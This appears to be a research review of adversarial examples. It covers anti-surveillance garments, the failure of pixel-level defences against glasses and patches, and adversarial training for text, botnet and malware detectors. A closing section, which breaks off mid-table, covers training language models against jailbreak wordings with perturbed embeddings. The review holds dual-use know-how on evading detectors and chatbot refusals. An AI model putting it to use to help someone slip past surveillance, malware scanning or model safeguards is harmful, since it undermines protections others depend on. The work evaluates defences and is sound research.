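The Berlin cameras are meant to recognise behaviour, such as fighting or lying on the ground, so evading person detection would matter there even if the face stayed visible. But such software may use *pose estimation*, which locates the limbs and joints. In the Mozilla Foundation's test, the garments that evaded the security camera failed against a pose-estimation model.

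### Bill Swearingen's patterns

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses reinforcement learning to generate patterns, and he says it has run about 31 million tests. According to TechSpot, its patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, Swearingen says he has beaten every model individually but is still looking for one pattern that works on many at once.

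The 11 models also perform different tasks. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition networks. Swearingen also distinguishes between the tasks, and the notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* call person detection and facial recognition "different problems".

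One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, which makes it a much more relevant target than a public model. In digital simulation, patterns covering the whole garment hid the person from this detector in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. The project sensibly uses a solid black garment of the same size as a control, but the summary doesn't give the black garment's score in those 240 trials.

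A search this large can produce winners by luck. Suppose every pattern hides a person in 10% of photos, and the software tries each pattern on six photos. One pattern in a million will succeed on all six, so a search through 31 million patterns would find about 31 that look perfect but are no better than the rest. Testing the winners on new pictures guards against this, and according to hamradio.my, Swearingen scores patterns on people the search hasn't used.

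In a public demonstration at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, and that the wheels were a problem. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, but confirming that would take repeated drives and a control car in a plain wrap. A car is also rigid, so the result is little evidence of whether a pattern would work on a hoodie.

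Buyers committed money without waiting for a test on clothing. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters, rawveg reports in *The Camouflage Hoodie*. Fast Company Middle East says each garment in the limited edition will have its own pattern. A good result for one hoodie would therefore not automatically apply to another.

### Garments already on sale

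A reporter for the Mozilla Foundation ran a rare independent test of commercial products. She set an Imou camera to alert her phone when it detected a human, then walked past it in normal clothes and again wearing each product. All four products from Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing prevented the alert.

The test involved one person and one camera, and she doesn't report any walks in a plain garment of the same shape. A missing alert is also indirect evidence. Some home cameras wait a while before sending another alert, which would make any garment look effective on a second walk.

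The Mozilla Foundation reports that the Italian brand Cap_able tests its knitwear on YOLO. According to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, the company claims that its clothes hide wearers from facial recognition. NtechLab, which sells face recognition, replied that its technology works anyway. NtechLab has an interest in saying this, but a YOLO test can't disprove it, because YOLO's person detector doesn't identify anyone.

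### Protection and protest

The Guardian covered the trend in July 2026. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told the paper that such clothing offers "practicality of protection" and makes a public statement, according to The Week. Vollebak doesn't currently make any, according to *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026). Nicole Scheller, whose Leipzig brand Urban Privacy does make it, also thinks the clothes can protect identity and raise awareness because they are so eye-catching. Neither names a detector or a success rate in the remarks The Week quotes.

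Security expert Bruce Schneier worries that the clothes are "mostly security theater". He argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that nobody has reason to trust them without serious testing, and he doesn't want people to rely on them by mistake. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) similarly criticized researchers for public claims that sometimes went well beyond their tests. People who use an unreliable disguise for protection may face danger.

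The two sides disagree more about whether the clothing protects its wearer than about whether it works as protest. A shirt can express opposition to surveillance even if every camera detects its wearer, and Weckert says that his is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. Protest and protection can also conflict, since a striking shirt is easy to describe in a search. Swearingen told Wilmore that he would like a scarf so ordinary that the person in the next seat has no idea what it does. Such a scarf would suit somebody who wants to avoid attention, but it would express little opposition to surveillance.

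### Why a buyer can't check, and what an update changes

A buyer can test the shirt at home with a public version of YOLO, but "works on YOLO" is a vague claim because the name covers many models with different weights. In the noRecognition simulations, patterns hid people from a standard YOLOv5 90% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the YOLOv5 detector taken from the camera, though the patterns may have differed. The stop-sign stickers that fooled public detectors but mostly failed on real cars are another reason to be cautious about a home test.

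Someone wearing such a shirt on the street can't tell whether it works. The operator doesn't publish the model or its detection threshold, and nobody tells passers-by when the software has detected them.

A pattern may also lose its effect when a detector is retrained, because it was tuned to the old weights. The developer can even photograph people in the shirt, label them as people and add the pictures to the training data. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline to keep developers from doing this, but a camera company can buy whatever he sells. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of the YOLO detector. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, says in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* that it is "just not possible" for her garments to protect people forever.

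A detector update doesn't necessarily defeat a pattern, since some patterns transfer between models, but the wearer won't know when it does. Even if the shirt works today, as Swearingen says, "You're still on video". If the operator keeps the recording, somebody could run newer software on it next year, and the shirt would have to fool that software too.

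## Whether protection against small pixel changes protects against objects

Retraining a detector on pictures of one adversarial shirt protects it mainly against that shirt. Much of the research on defences aims more broadly for a network that gives the right answer despite any small change an attacker makes to the pixels. Such a network might also resist adversarial glasses and shirts, since these reach it as pixels too.

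The argument for this hope runs as follows:

1. Every physical attack reaches the model as a change to pixel values.
2. The defended model gives the right answer after any change in a set *S*.
3. The change that the physical attack causes lies in *S*.
4. Therefore, the defended model withstands the physical attack.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true of any model that takes its input from a camera. It covers only that model, so defending a face recogniser doesn't help if the attack makes the face detector miss the face. Researchers have worked hardest on the second premise. The third is the requirement, from Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem, that the permitted changes include every change a real object could cause.

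### Training on attacked pictures

There are two main ways to secure the second premise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the first, *adversarial training*, its standard form. The network learns from attacked pictures instead of clean ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

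Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for a training picture, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change in *S* that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the developer adjusts θ to keep the loss low even with that change.

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum by repeating the step

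$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π moves the picture back into the permitted range. If a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and each step is 3, then three steps upward give 123, 126 and 129, and Π cuts the last to 128.

If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no permitted attack works. But nobody can search all of *S*. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were close together. This suggests that much worse changes, if they exist, are hard to find by following gradients. The loss also stays small for only some pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, their best network was 46% accurate under the strongest attack.

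Mądry and colleagues defined *S* by limiting how much any pixel could change, as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". The limits have stayed small. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected four high-performing classifiers for its experiments, all trained with a limit of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Voting over noisy copies

The second method, *randomized smoothing*, works with any classifier *f*. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

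$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise *z* is independent for each pixel value and has standard deviation σ. An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the most common answer can't change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a shift is safe. If *f* gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

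$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that *f* gives the top answer for 98% of the copies and the runner-up for 2%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05, Φ⁻¹(0.02) is −2.05, and *R* is about 1.03.

Unlike adversarial training, this method gives a proof for each picture, but the proof holds only with high confidence because the system estimates the probabilities from a sample. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3.

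They also proved that the guarantee can't extend beyond *R*. For any larger change, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer once smoothed. The classifier in use may still be right, but the two probabilities aren't enough to prove it.

### The size of a pair of glasses

A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 values, and glasses that cover 6.5% of the picture change about 9,784 of them. Suppose the glasses change each of those values by 100, roughly the difference between medium skin and a dark frame. The table compares this change with the largest one that a budget of 8 permits.

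| | Largest single change | L2 norm | L2 norm on the 0 to 1 scale | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 8 | 8 | 3,104 | 12.2 | 1,204,224 |
| Glasses, each value changed by 100 | 100 | 9,890 | 38.8 | 978,400 |

The glasses change pixels by more than 12 times the budget of 8 levels, so they are not in *S* and the third premise is false. Frames within the budget would have to match the skin behind them to within 8 levels, which would make them nearly invisible, so even ordinary black glasses are outside *S*.

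The glasses are also far outside the range that smoothing can certify. With an L2 norm of 1, an attacker could change each of the 9,784 values by only 2.6 levels. More noise wouldn't solve the problem. If the classifier gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, $p_A$ would be at least 0.99997 with 95% confidence, and *R* would be about 4σ. Certifying a radius of 39 would therefore require a σ of nearly 10, which is almost ten times the difference between black and white.

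Noise with a σ of 0.5 makes a picture look terrible, but it can't mask the effect of a pair of glasses. The noise moves the picture in a random direction, and typically by only 0.5 along the direction in which the glasses move it by 39.

A developer can't enlarge the pixel budget either. With a budget of 128, an attacker could turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no network could tell the pictures apart. The budget has to be small if the attacker may change the whole picture.

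The mismatch extends beyond glasses. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey updated in 2026, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out that physical attackers usually make their patterns visible on purpose so that cameras can capture them. Such patterns will usually be too strong to fall within *S*.

The defences may still work against glasses even though the argument for them has a false premise, and the last column of the table gives some reason for optimism. If the network were equally sensitive to every pixel, and its score changed in proportion to the pixel values, the glasses would do 81% as much damage as the worst change within the budget. But a face recogniser probably relies heavily on the area around the eyes. If it is twice as sensitive there as on average, the glasses would do 1.6 times as much damage as that worst change. The assumption of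 proportional change is also doubtful for changes as large as 100, so the question needs an experiment.

### The first test on glasses and stop signs

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) ran the first such experiment on deep networks for images. They used Sharif and colleagues' glasses and Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers to test both defences, which had held up well against digital attacks.

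The face recogniser distinguished ten celebrities with 98.9% accuracy on clean photos. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, drew the glasses onto the photos and used up to 300 optimisation steps to try to dodge recognition. Wu and colleagues trained defended versions with pixel budgets of 4 and 8. Training made no progress with a budget of 16, so they also tried a curriculum that doubled the budget in stages from 4 to 32.

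The most robust version, with a budget of 8, was less than 40% accurate against strong attacks. On clean photos it was less than 70% accurate, compared with about 98.9% for the undefended network. The curriculum versions did much better on clean photos but were far less robust. Smoothing did worst, with accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak attacks and often close to zero against strong ones.

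The stop-sign test used 40 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Wu and colleagues also tested patches, which the attacker can place anywhere to push the network towards one chosen answer. The table shows accuracy under attack, with the settings they considered best for each defence.

| Simulated attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 25% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
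| Patch covering 5% of a traffic sign picture | 76% | 87% | 83% |
| Patch covering 25% of a traffic sign picture | 22% | 41% | 33% |
| Patch covering 5% of a face picture | 81% | 48% | 62% |
| Patch covering 25% of a face picture | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Both defences helped with traffic signs, but not enough to rely on. The stop-sign test used 40 signs, so 42.5% is 17 correct answers and 25% is 10. The 95% confidence intervals, about 27% to 59% and 13% to 41%, overlap, so this test alone is weak evidence that adversarial training helped.

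Smoothing may have done better on signs than on faces because the sign pictures are so small. A sticker that covers 5% of a 32 by 32 picture and changes each value by 100 has an L2 norm of about 5 on the 0 to 1 scale, compared with 39 for the glasses. That is well outside the certified range, but much closer to it than the glasses are.

A defence against small pixel changes can make a network more vulnerable to an object. With the small patch on faces, all eight adversarially trained versions were less accurate than the undefended network, and the best reached only 57%. Lower accuracy on clean photos can't explain this, since several versions were more than 94% accurate without a patch. Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore faint detail and rely on a few strong features, which a patch can easily imitate.

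### Why the defences failed

These results have two possible explanations. The training may have failed to make the networks robust even to small changes, in which case the second premise fails. Or the networks may have been robust to small changes but not to objects, in which case the third premise fails.

To find out, Wu and colleagues attacked the same kinds of network with the small changes that the defences were meant to resist.

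| Small-change attack | No defence | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, each value changed by up to 8 | 0% | 74% (adversarial training) |
| Faces, L2 norm up to 3 | 3% | 83% (smoothing) |
| Traffic signs, each value changed by up to 8 | 25% | 87% (adversarial training) |
| Traffic signs, L2 norm up to 1 | 26% | 76% (smoothing) |

The defences worked against the attacks they were designed for, so they probably failed against glasses mainly because objects differ from small pixel changes. Smoothing on faces is the clearest case, with 83% accuracy against small changes and less than 20% against glasses.

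The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small-change attacks took only 20 steps and the glasses attack took up to 300. More steps can make an attack stronger. When Wu and colleagues went from 7 steps to 20, the accuracy of the adversarially trained face network in the table fell only from 76% to 74% at a budget of 8, but from 46% to 36% at a budget of 16. That network was trained with a budget of 16, so even at that budget the second premise failed for nearly two thirds of the photos.

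Conversely, a network protected against objects can still be vulnerable to small pixel changes. Wu and colleagues trained other face networks on pictures partly covered by adversarial rectangles, which protected them well against the glasses. When each pixel value could change by up to 4, however, these networks were at most 3.4% accurate, compared with 1.7% for the undefended network.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about digital attacks. It tested defended networks on several kinds of image change that were not used in training, and found that the defences provided little protection.

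### Whether a defended detector sees through real clothes

Wu and colleagues drew the glasses onto images of faces instead of having people wear them. They argue that this makes the attack stronger than a real one, because a drawn pattern doesn't have to survive printing or changes of viewpoint. This makes their results a good lower limit on how well the defences would do in practice, but the results don't show that printed glasses would defeat a defended network. Printing removed about four fifths of the effect of Biton and colleagues' patches on one detector, and a defended network might be able to handle a pattern weakened in this way.

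Simulations are a reasonable but imperfect guide to how defences perform against printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 photos of printed patches, taken at several distances, angles and light levels, to test defences designed specifically for patches. Defences that did well digitally generally did well on the photos too. One exception, a method that removes suspected patches from the picture, often removed the people as well.

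Zhang and colleagues ran the missing physical test of adversarial training in 2025. They used two versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, one undefended and one adversarially trained with a budget of 4. They printed several sets of shirts and trousers, each with a pattern optimised against different detectors, and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles. The table shows how often each set hid the wearer.

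| Clothes optimised against | Undefended detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended detector | 96% | 5% |
| The trained detector | 68% | 77% |
| Both, plus a third detector | 96% | 65% |

In the first row, clothes that almost always fooled the ordinary detector almost never fooled the adversarially trained one, although the changes were far larger than any it had trained on. The second row shows that this protection depends on the attacker not preparing for it. The clothes covered the same parts of the body in both cases, so the 5% also serves as a control for the 77%, showing that the pattern, rather than the covering, hid the wearer.

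This largely answers the complaint that white-box tests are unrealistic. In the third row, one set of clothes worked on both detectors, so an attacker who can practise on both doesn't have to know which one a camera runs. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence may still fail. The clothes also might not work on a defended detector that the attacker had never seen, because the one in the table was among the three used to design the pattern.

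The test used frames from videos of two people, and these frames are not independent. Zhang and colleagues also counted a person as hidden if no box with a confidence above 0.5 matched the person well, so a different threshold would change the rates. But the gap between 5% and 77% is much too large for either limitation to explain.

### How much protection carries over in newer networks

Wu and colleagues' networks were small and old even for 2019, and their face recogniser lost a lot of accuracy in gaining limited robustness. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of defence on three more recent object detectors, with an attacker who had full knowledge of each one. The simulated attacks were a patch on the body and two kinds of clothing, one with a repeating pattern and one with a pattern resembling ordinary camouflage.

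Each cell gives two average precision scores for detecting people, where 100 is perfect. The first is after ordinary training, and the second is after adversarial training against small pixel changes.

| Detector | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 56.1 | 0.2 → 30.5 | 0.3 → 39.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 0.1 → 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 23.5 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 0.1 |

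Protection against small pixel changes gives some protection against objects. On Faster R-CNN this protection is substantial, and adversarial training barely lowered average precision without an attack, from 96.2 to 95.9. Wu and colleagues' finding that robustness greatly reduces accuracy on clean pictures therefore doesn't apply to this detector.

But the protection is hard to predict. Training on small changes made FCOS much worse against the patch and did nothing for DN-DETR against clothing. The training recipe also matters. Another version of Faster R-CNN that trained on small changes, but started from an ordinary network instead of an adversarially trained one, scored only 1.4 against the repeating pattern. A developer has to test a particular detector against a particular object to know whether it resists that object.

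Protection also depends on how freely the attacker can choose the pattern. Zhang and colleagues used an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from the same research as Li and colleagues' version. Its average precision in simulation was 6.0 against clothing whose every pixel they could choose, compared with 39.6 against the camouflage and 30.5 against the repeating pattern. The two papers' tests aren't identical, but the order makes sense because an attacker who has to make the clothes look like camouflage can't use most of the patterns that would fool the detector.

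Li and colleagues also measured what small pixel changes add to training with patches. When they trained Faster R-CNN only on pictures with patches, it scored 35.4 against the patch attack and less than 2 against each kind of clothing. When they also added faint changes across each whole training picture, the scores rose to 72.8 against the patch, 24.9 against the repeating pattern and 19.5 against the camouflage. So training on changes that no object could produce can help against objects, at least in combination with patches. Li and colleagues suggest this is because an object can appear anywhere in a picture and the faint changes cover every part of it.

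Wu and colleagues' main finding still holds, because none of the newer detectors is reliable against an attacker who prepares for the defence. But their results understated how much partial protection is possible and overstated its drawbacks.

### Attackers who didn't design for the defence

Partial protection helps most against attackers who reuse a pattern that someone else designed for another network. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested this situation on 127 image classifiers. They used three older networks to make ten patches, each meant to produce a particular wrong label, and pasted them onto 5,000 photos. Each patch covered about 5% of the picture.

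| Networks | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with ordinary training | 70–74% | 41–54% | 2–11% |
| Three with adversarial training | 54–64% | 39–50% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Three with much more training data | 74–84% | 51–77% | 1–10% |

The patches lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by 13 to 16 percentage points and that of the ordinary ones by 20 to 28. But the adversarially trained networks were less accurate to begin with, so the two groups ended up about equally accurate. Two of the three networks with more training data did better than both groups, at 73% and 77%, without any adversarial training. An operator who cares only about accuracy under this kind of attack may gain more from collecting data than from adversarial training.

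Adversarial training had a much clearer effect on how often networks gave the attacker's chosen label, and the trained networks almost never did. If the same were true of face recognition, it would protect better against impersonation than against dodging. A phone that has to keep out everyone but its owner would benefit more than a camera that has to spot people on a watchlist. Wu and colleagues' experiments with glasses don't settle this, because they only tested dodging. Pintor and colleagues also didn't optimise any patches against the defended networks, and Zhang and colleagues' results with clothes show how much difference that can make.

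## Whether unrealistic training examples help in text, network traffic and malware

Training on faint pixel changes that no garment could produce gave some detectors partial protection against adversarial clothes. People who defend malware scanners, network monitors and text classifiers would also like to train on unrealistic examples, because realistic ones are slow to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. A standard gradient attack altered the feature vector of a Windows program in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edits the program and checks that it still works took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. Making 10,000 examples would take 20 seconds with the first attack and more than five days with the second. The gap was much smaller in the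 other two domains, where realistic examples took 7.9 times as long for network traffic and 3.8 to 4.7 times as long for text.

The researchers trained models on equal numbers of realistic and unrealistic examples, then attacked all the models with realistic ones. They call an example realistic if it obeys the rules of its domain, such as grammar in text or the arithmetic of network traffic.

### Misspellings and synonyms

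For text, the unrealistic attack replaces single characters, which turns "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic one replaces words with synonyms and produces "faintly executed comedy". That phrase is also unnatural, but a proofreading tool caught only 7% of the synonym examples, compared with 87% of the misspelt ones. The table shows how often a small language model still classified texts correctly under the synonym attack.

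| Texts | No adversarial training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Tweets, offensive or not | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News, by topic | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

Misspellings gave between 12% and 31% of the improvement that synonyms gave. Four times as much training on misspellings did not close the gap.

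The comparison favours synonyms, because the models trained on synonyms were tested against the same attack they had trained on. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested a different synonym attack that neither group of models had trained on. Against that attack, training on misspellings gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did, so misspellings look rather better than in the first comparison. Neither kind of training made the models safe. Even after training on synonyms, the film review model was wrong more than 80% of the time under attack.

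### Botnet traffic

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. The realistic attack on botnet traffic detectors was FENCE, which keeps the traffic's features consistent with each other as it changes them. If it adds packets, for example, it also adds bytes. FENCE changes feature vectors, so nobody sent any altered traffic. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, and all of its examples had inconsistent features.

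Training on the unrealistic examples raised the share of attacked botnet traffic that the detector caught to 100% for all three botnets, from 0% for Neris, 85% for Rbot and 71% for Virut. Training on FENCE itself also gave 100% each time, but it did more damage to performance without an attack. For Virut, the chance that the detector rated a random botnet flow as more suspicious than a random normal one fell from 80% to 72% after training on FENCE, but only to 79% after the unrealistic training. Perfect robustness for Rbot is of little use, because the same measure was 64% even before any adversarial training, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

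Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and FENCE changed only one other feature substantially. A detector that learns not to rely on this number can probably resist both attacks.

### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It had 100 trees and used 24,222 features. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it on 1,500 examples from each of four attacks, then tested it on malware that a genetic algorithm had edited to evade detection.

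| Training examples | Examples that obey the rules | Attacked malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| Gradient attack on features | 0% | 76.83% |
| Genetic search on features, without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| Genetic search on features, with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| Edited programs | 100% | 95.24% |

None of the feature-space attacks helped, and increasing the number of examples to 6,000 made no difference. The gradient attack may have failed because the researchers made its examples on a separate neural network, since a random forest has no gradient. This doesn't explain why the genetic searches failed, because they need no gradient.

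The genetic search with rules is the most informative case because its examples obeyed every rule the researchers had written down, yet did not resemble what the attacker does. They were also slow to make, at 36 seconds each. The search changed almost only the features that count how often each byte value occurs, while the real edits also changed hundreds of features that describe which system functions a program imports.

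### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by comparing where the attacks move an example. Their first measure is the cosine similarity between the realistic and unrealistic changes, which is 1 if both point in the same direction.

The second, called *aggressiveness*, is the distance an attack moves the example divided by the distance from the original to the nearest ordinary example that the model correctly puts in the class the attacker wants.

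In a made-up example with two features, a malicious file is at (0, 0) and the nearest harmless file is 10 units away. A realistic attack moves the malicious file to (4, 3), and an unrealistic one moves it to (2, 0). The cosine of the angle between the two moves is 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8, so their directions are similar. The realistic attack has an aggressiveness of 5/10 = 0.5, and the unrealistic one has an aggressiveness of 2/10 = 0.2.

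By their account, unrealistic examples help if they change the original input in the same direction as realistic ones and by about as much. The last column below shows the improvement from training on unrealistic examples as a share of the improvement from training on realistic ones.

| Data | Cosine | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
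| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware (gradient attack) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The account fits malware, where the directions differed and the real edits went about 2,000 times as far as the unrealistic ones. But it doesn't explain why botnet detectors gained so much more than text classifiers. Realistic and unrealistic attacks matched in direction as well for film reviews as for Neris, and much better in distance, yet training on misspellings gave less than a third of the benefit. For Neris and Virut, the unrealistic examples went only a quarter as far as the realistic ones and still gave full protection.

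Part of the problem may be that the text figures measure something different. The researchers compared feature vectors for botnets and malware, but for text they compared the model's last hidden activations. Those activations nearly determine the model's output, so any two attacks that succeed on the same text will tend to have changed them in the same way. A cosine similarity of 0.89 at that layer is therefore weaker evidence that the attacks are alike than it would be at the input.

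For text, they add that the synonym examples were more spread out and so covered more of the model's weak spots. This is plausible, but they measure spread by summing distances over all successful examples, so an attack that succeeds more often scores higher even if its examples are no more scattered.

The malware distances are also uncertain. The paper gives a standard deviation of 629 for the genetic search with rules and 0 for the edited programs. But the genetic search's average aggressiveness is 0.02, and a few thousand positive numbers with that average can't vary so much, so 629 is probably the figure for the edited programs. If so, a few extreme cases account for most of the edited programs' average of 42.

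A stronger test would make an unrealistic attack change examples more, or in a more realistic direction, and then check whether training on those examples helped. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest this as future work.

### Features that an attacker can't change

Training on unrealistic examples can sometimes help malware detectors. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. They altered the feature vectors of malicious files to evade a detector, added the altered vectors to the training data as malware, retrained the detector and repeated the process. Then they attacked the detector with a program that edits real PDFs and checks in an isolated environment that the edited files still do harm.

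They also tried a small correction to the training, which was to leave *conserved* features unchanged. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function, as deleting the script that carries out the attack would. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files failed to evade each detector.

| Detector | Original | Trained on altered vectors | Same, conserved features fixed | Trained on the realistic attack |
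|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate (content, as numbers) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate (content, as yes or no) | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on altered feature vectors was enough for PDFRate but not for SL2013 and Hidost, the two detectors that look at file structure. Holding the conserved features constant in those vectors closed most or all of the gap, although only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved.

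In Pierazzi and colleagues' framework, the correction removes changes from Ω that no working malware could make. An Ω that is too large can harm training, though it does little harm in a proof of safety. If some of the altered vectors represent files that have lost their harmful script, the detector learns to classify harmless files as malicious. This probably explains why SL2013 also did better on ordinary files when the conserved features stayed fixed.

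A detector that used only the 8 conserved features stopped the realistic attack every time. But it missed 11% of ordinary malware and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files, so it would be of little practical use. When Tong and colleagues used standard statistical selection to choose 8 features, only 3 were conserved, because features common in malware are often signs of a careless author and easy to change.

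In the last row of the table, PDFRate withstood the attack without any adversarial training when each feature was recorded as yes or no instead of as a number, which surprised the researchers. The choice of features can evidently matter more than the choice of training examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) similarly found that robustness depended on the data, features, type of classifier and training settings as well as the task. They found realistic examples crucial mainly for keeping performance on ordinary files, especially with linear classifiers.

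### When realistic training is too narrow

*How to Train your Antivirus* argues that malware detectors should train on changes an attacker could actually make, and possibly only on those, because training on unrealistic changes can weaken a detector against realistic ones. For attacks using the kinds of edit included in training, its method reduced the success rate against a component of a commercial antivirus product from about 100% to about 0%.

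Tong and colleagues' results cast doubt on the "no others". They tested their PDF detectors on five more attacks, and the detectors trained on the one realistic attack often failed. Against an attack called MalGAN, most of them caught nothing, while the detectors trained on altered vectors with conserved features held fixed caught everything. MalGAN's examples were themselves only vectors, which may have favoured the second group. But the same pattern appeared with real files, in an attack that exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction. The version of PDFRate trained on the realistic attack was 30% robust to it, and the version trained on altered vectors was 100% robust.

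A single realistic attack covers only part of what attackers can do. A search over vectors may cover more of it, along with many changes that are impossible in practice. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to Android malware. It trains a detector on vectors that don't have to include realistic side effects, and adds a second model that flags unusual apps for further analysis. On one dataset, the system lost less than 2.16 percentage points of accuracy without an attack and was at least 83.45% accurate under 27 attacks, except when the attacker imitated many harmless apps in turn and kept whichever version worked best.

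### Language models trained on altered embeddings

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but some wordings get past the refusal. Developers can search for such wordings and train the model to refuse them too, but this takes a great deal of computation. Altering the token embeddings directly takes less computation, although the result almost never corresponds to a real text.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether this protects against real text attacks. With *e* for the embeddings of a harmful request, their training solves

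$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid e+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid e+\delta)\big]$$

where δ is the change that makes the harmful answer most likely, and no token's vector may move by more than ε. The model also trains on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Generating one altered embedding took about 1/128 of the computation of one text attack, and the whole training took 1/299 of the computation of an earlier text-based defence. Every model became considerably more robust to text attacks on average, though two remained weak against one of the attacks. The same training without altered embeddings gave no protection, so the protection came from the alterations.

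Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that protection against altered embeddings carries over to text attacks, but some of their evidence is thin. They tested on 40 requests and reported a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to altered embeddings and resistance to a text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Google's Gemma.

*MixAT* (2025) used a stricter test that counts a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds. An attacker can try them all, so this measure is closer to the real risk than the success rate of any single attack.

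| Model | No defence | Trained on embeddings | Trained on rephrased text | Trained on both |
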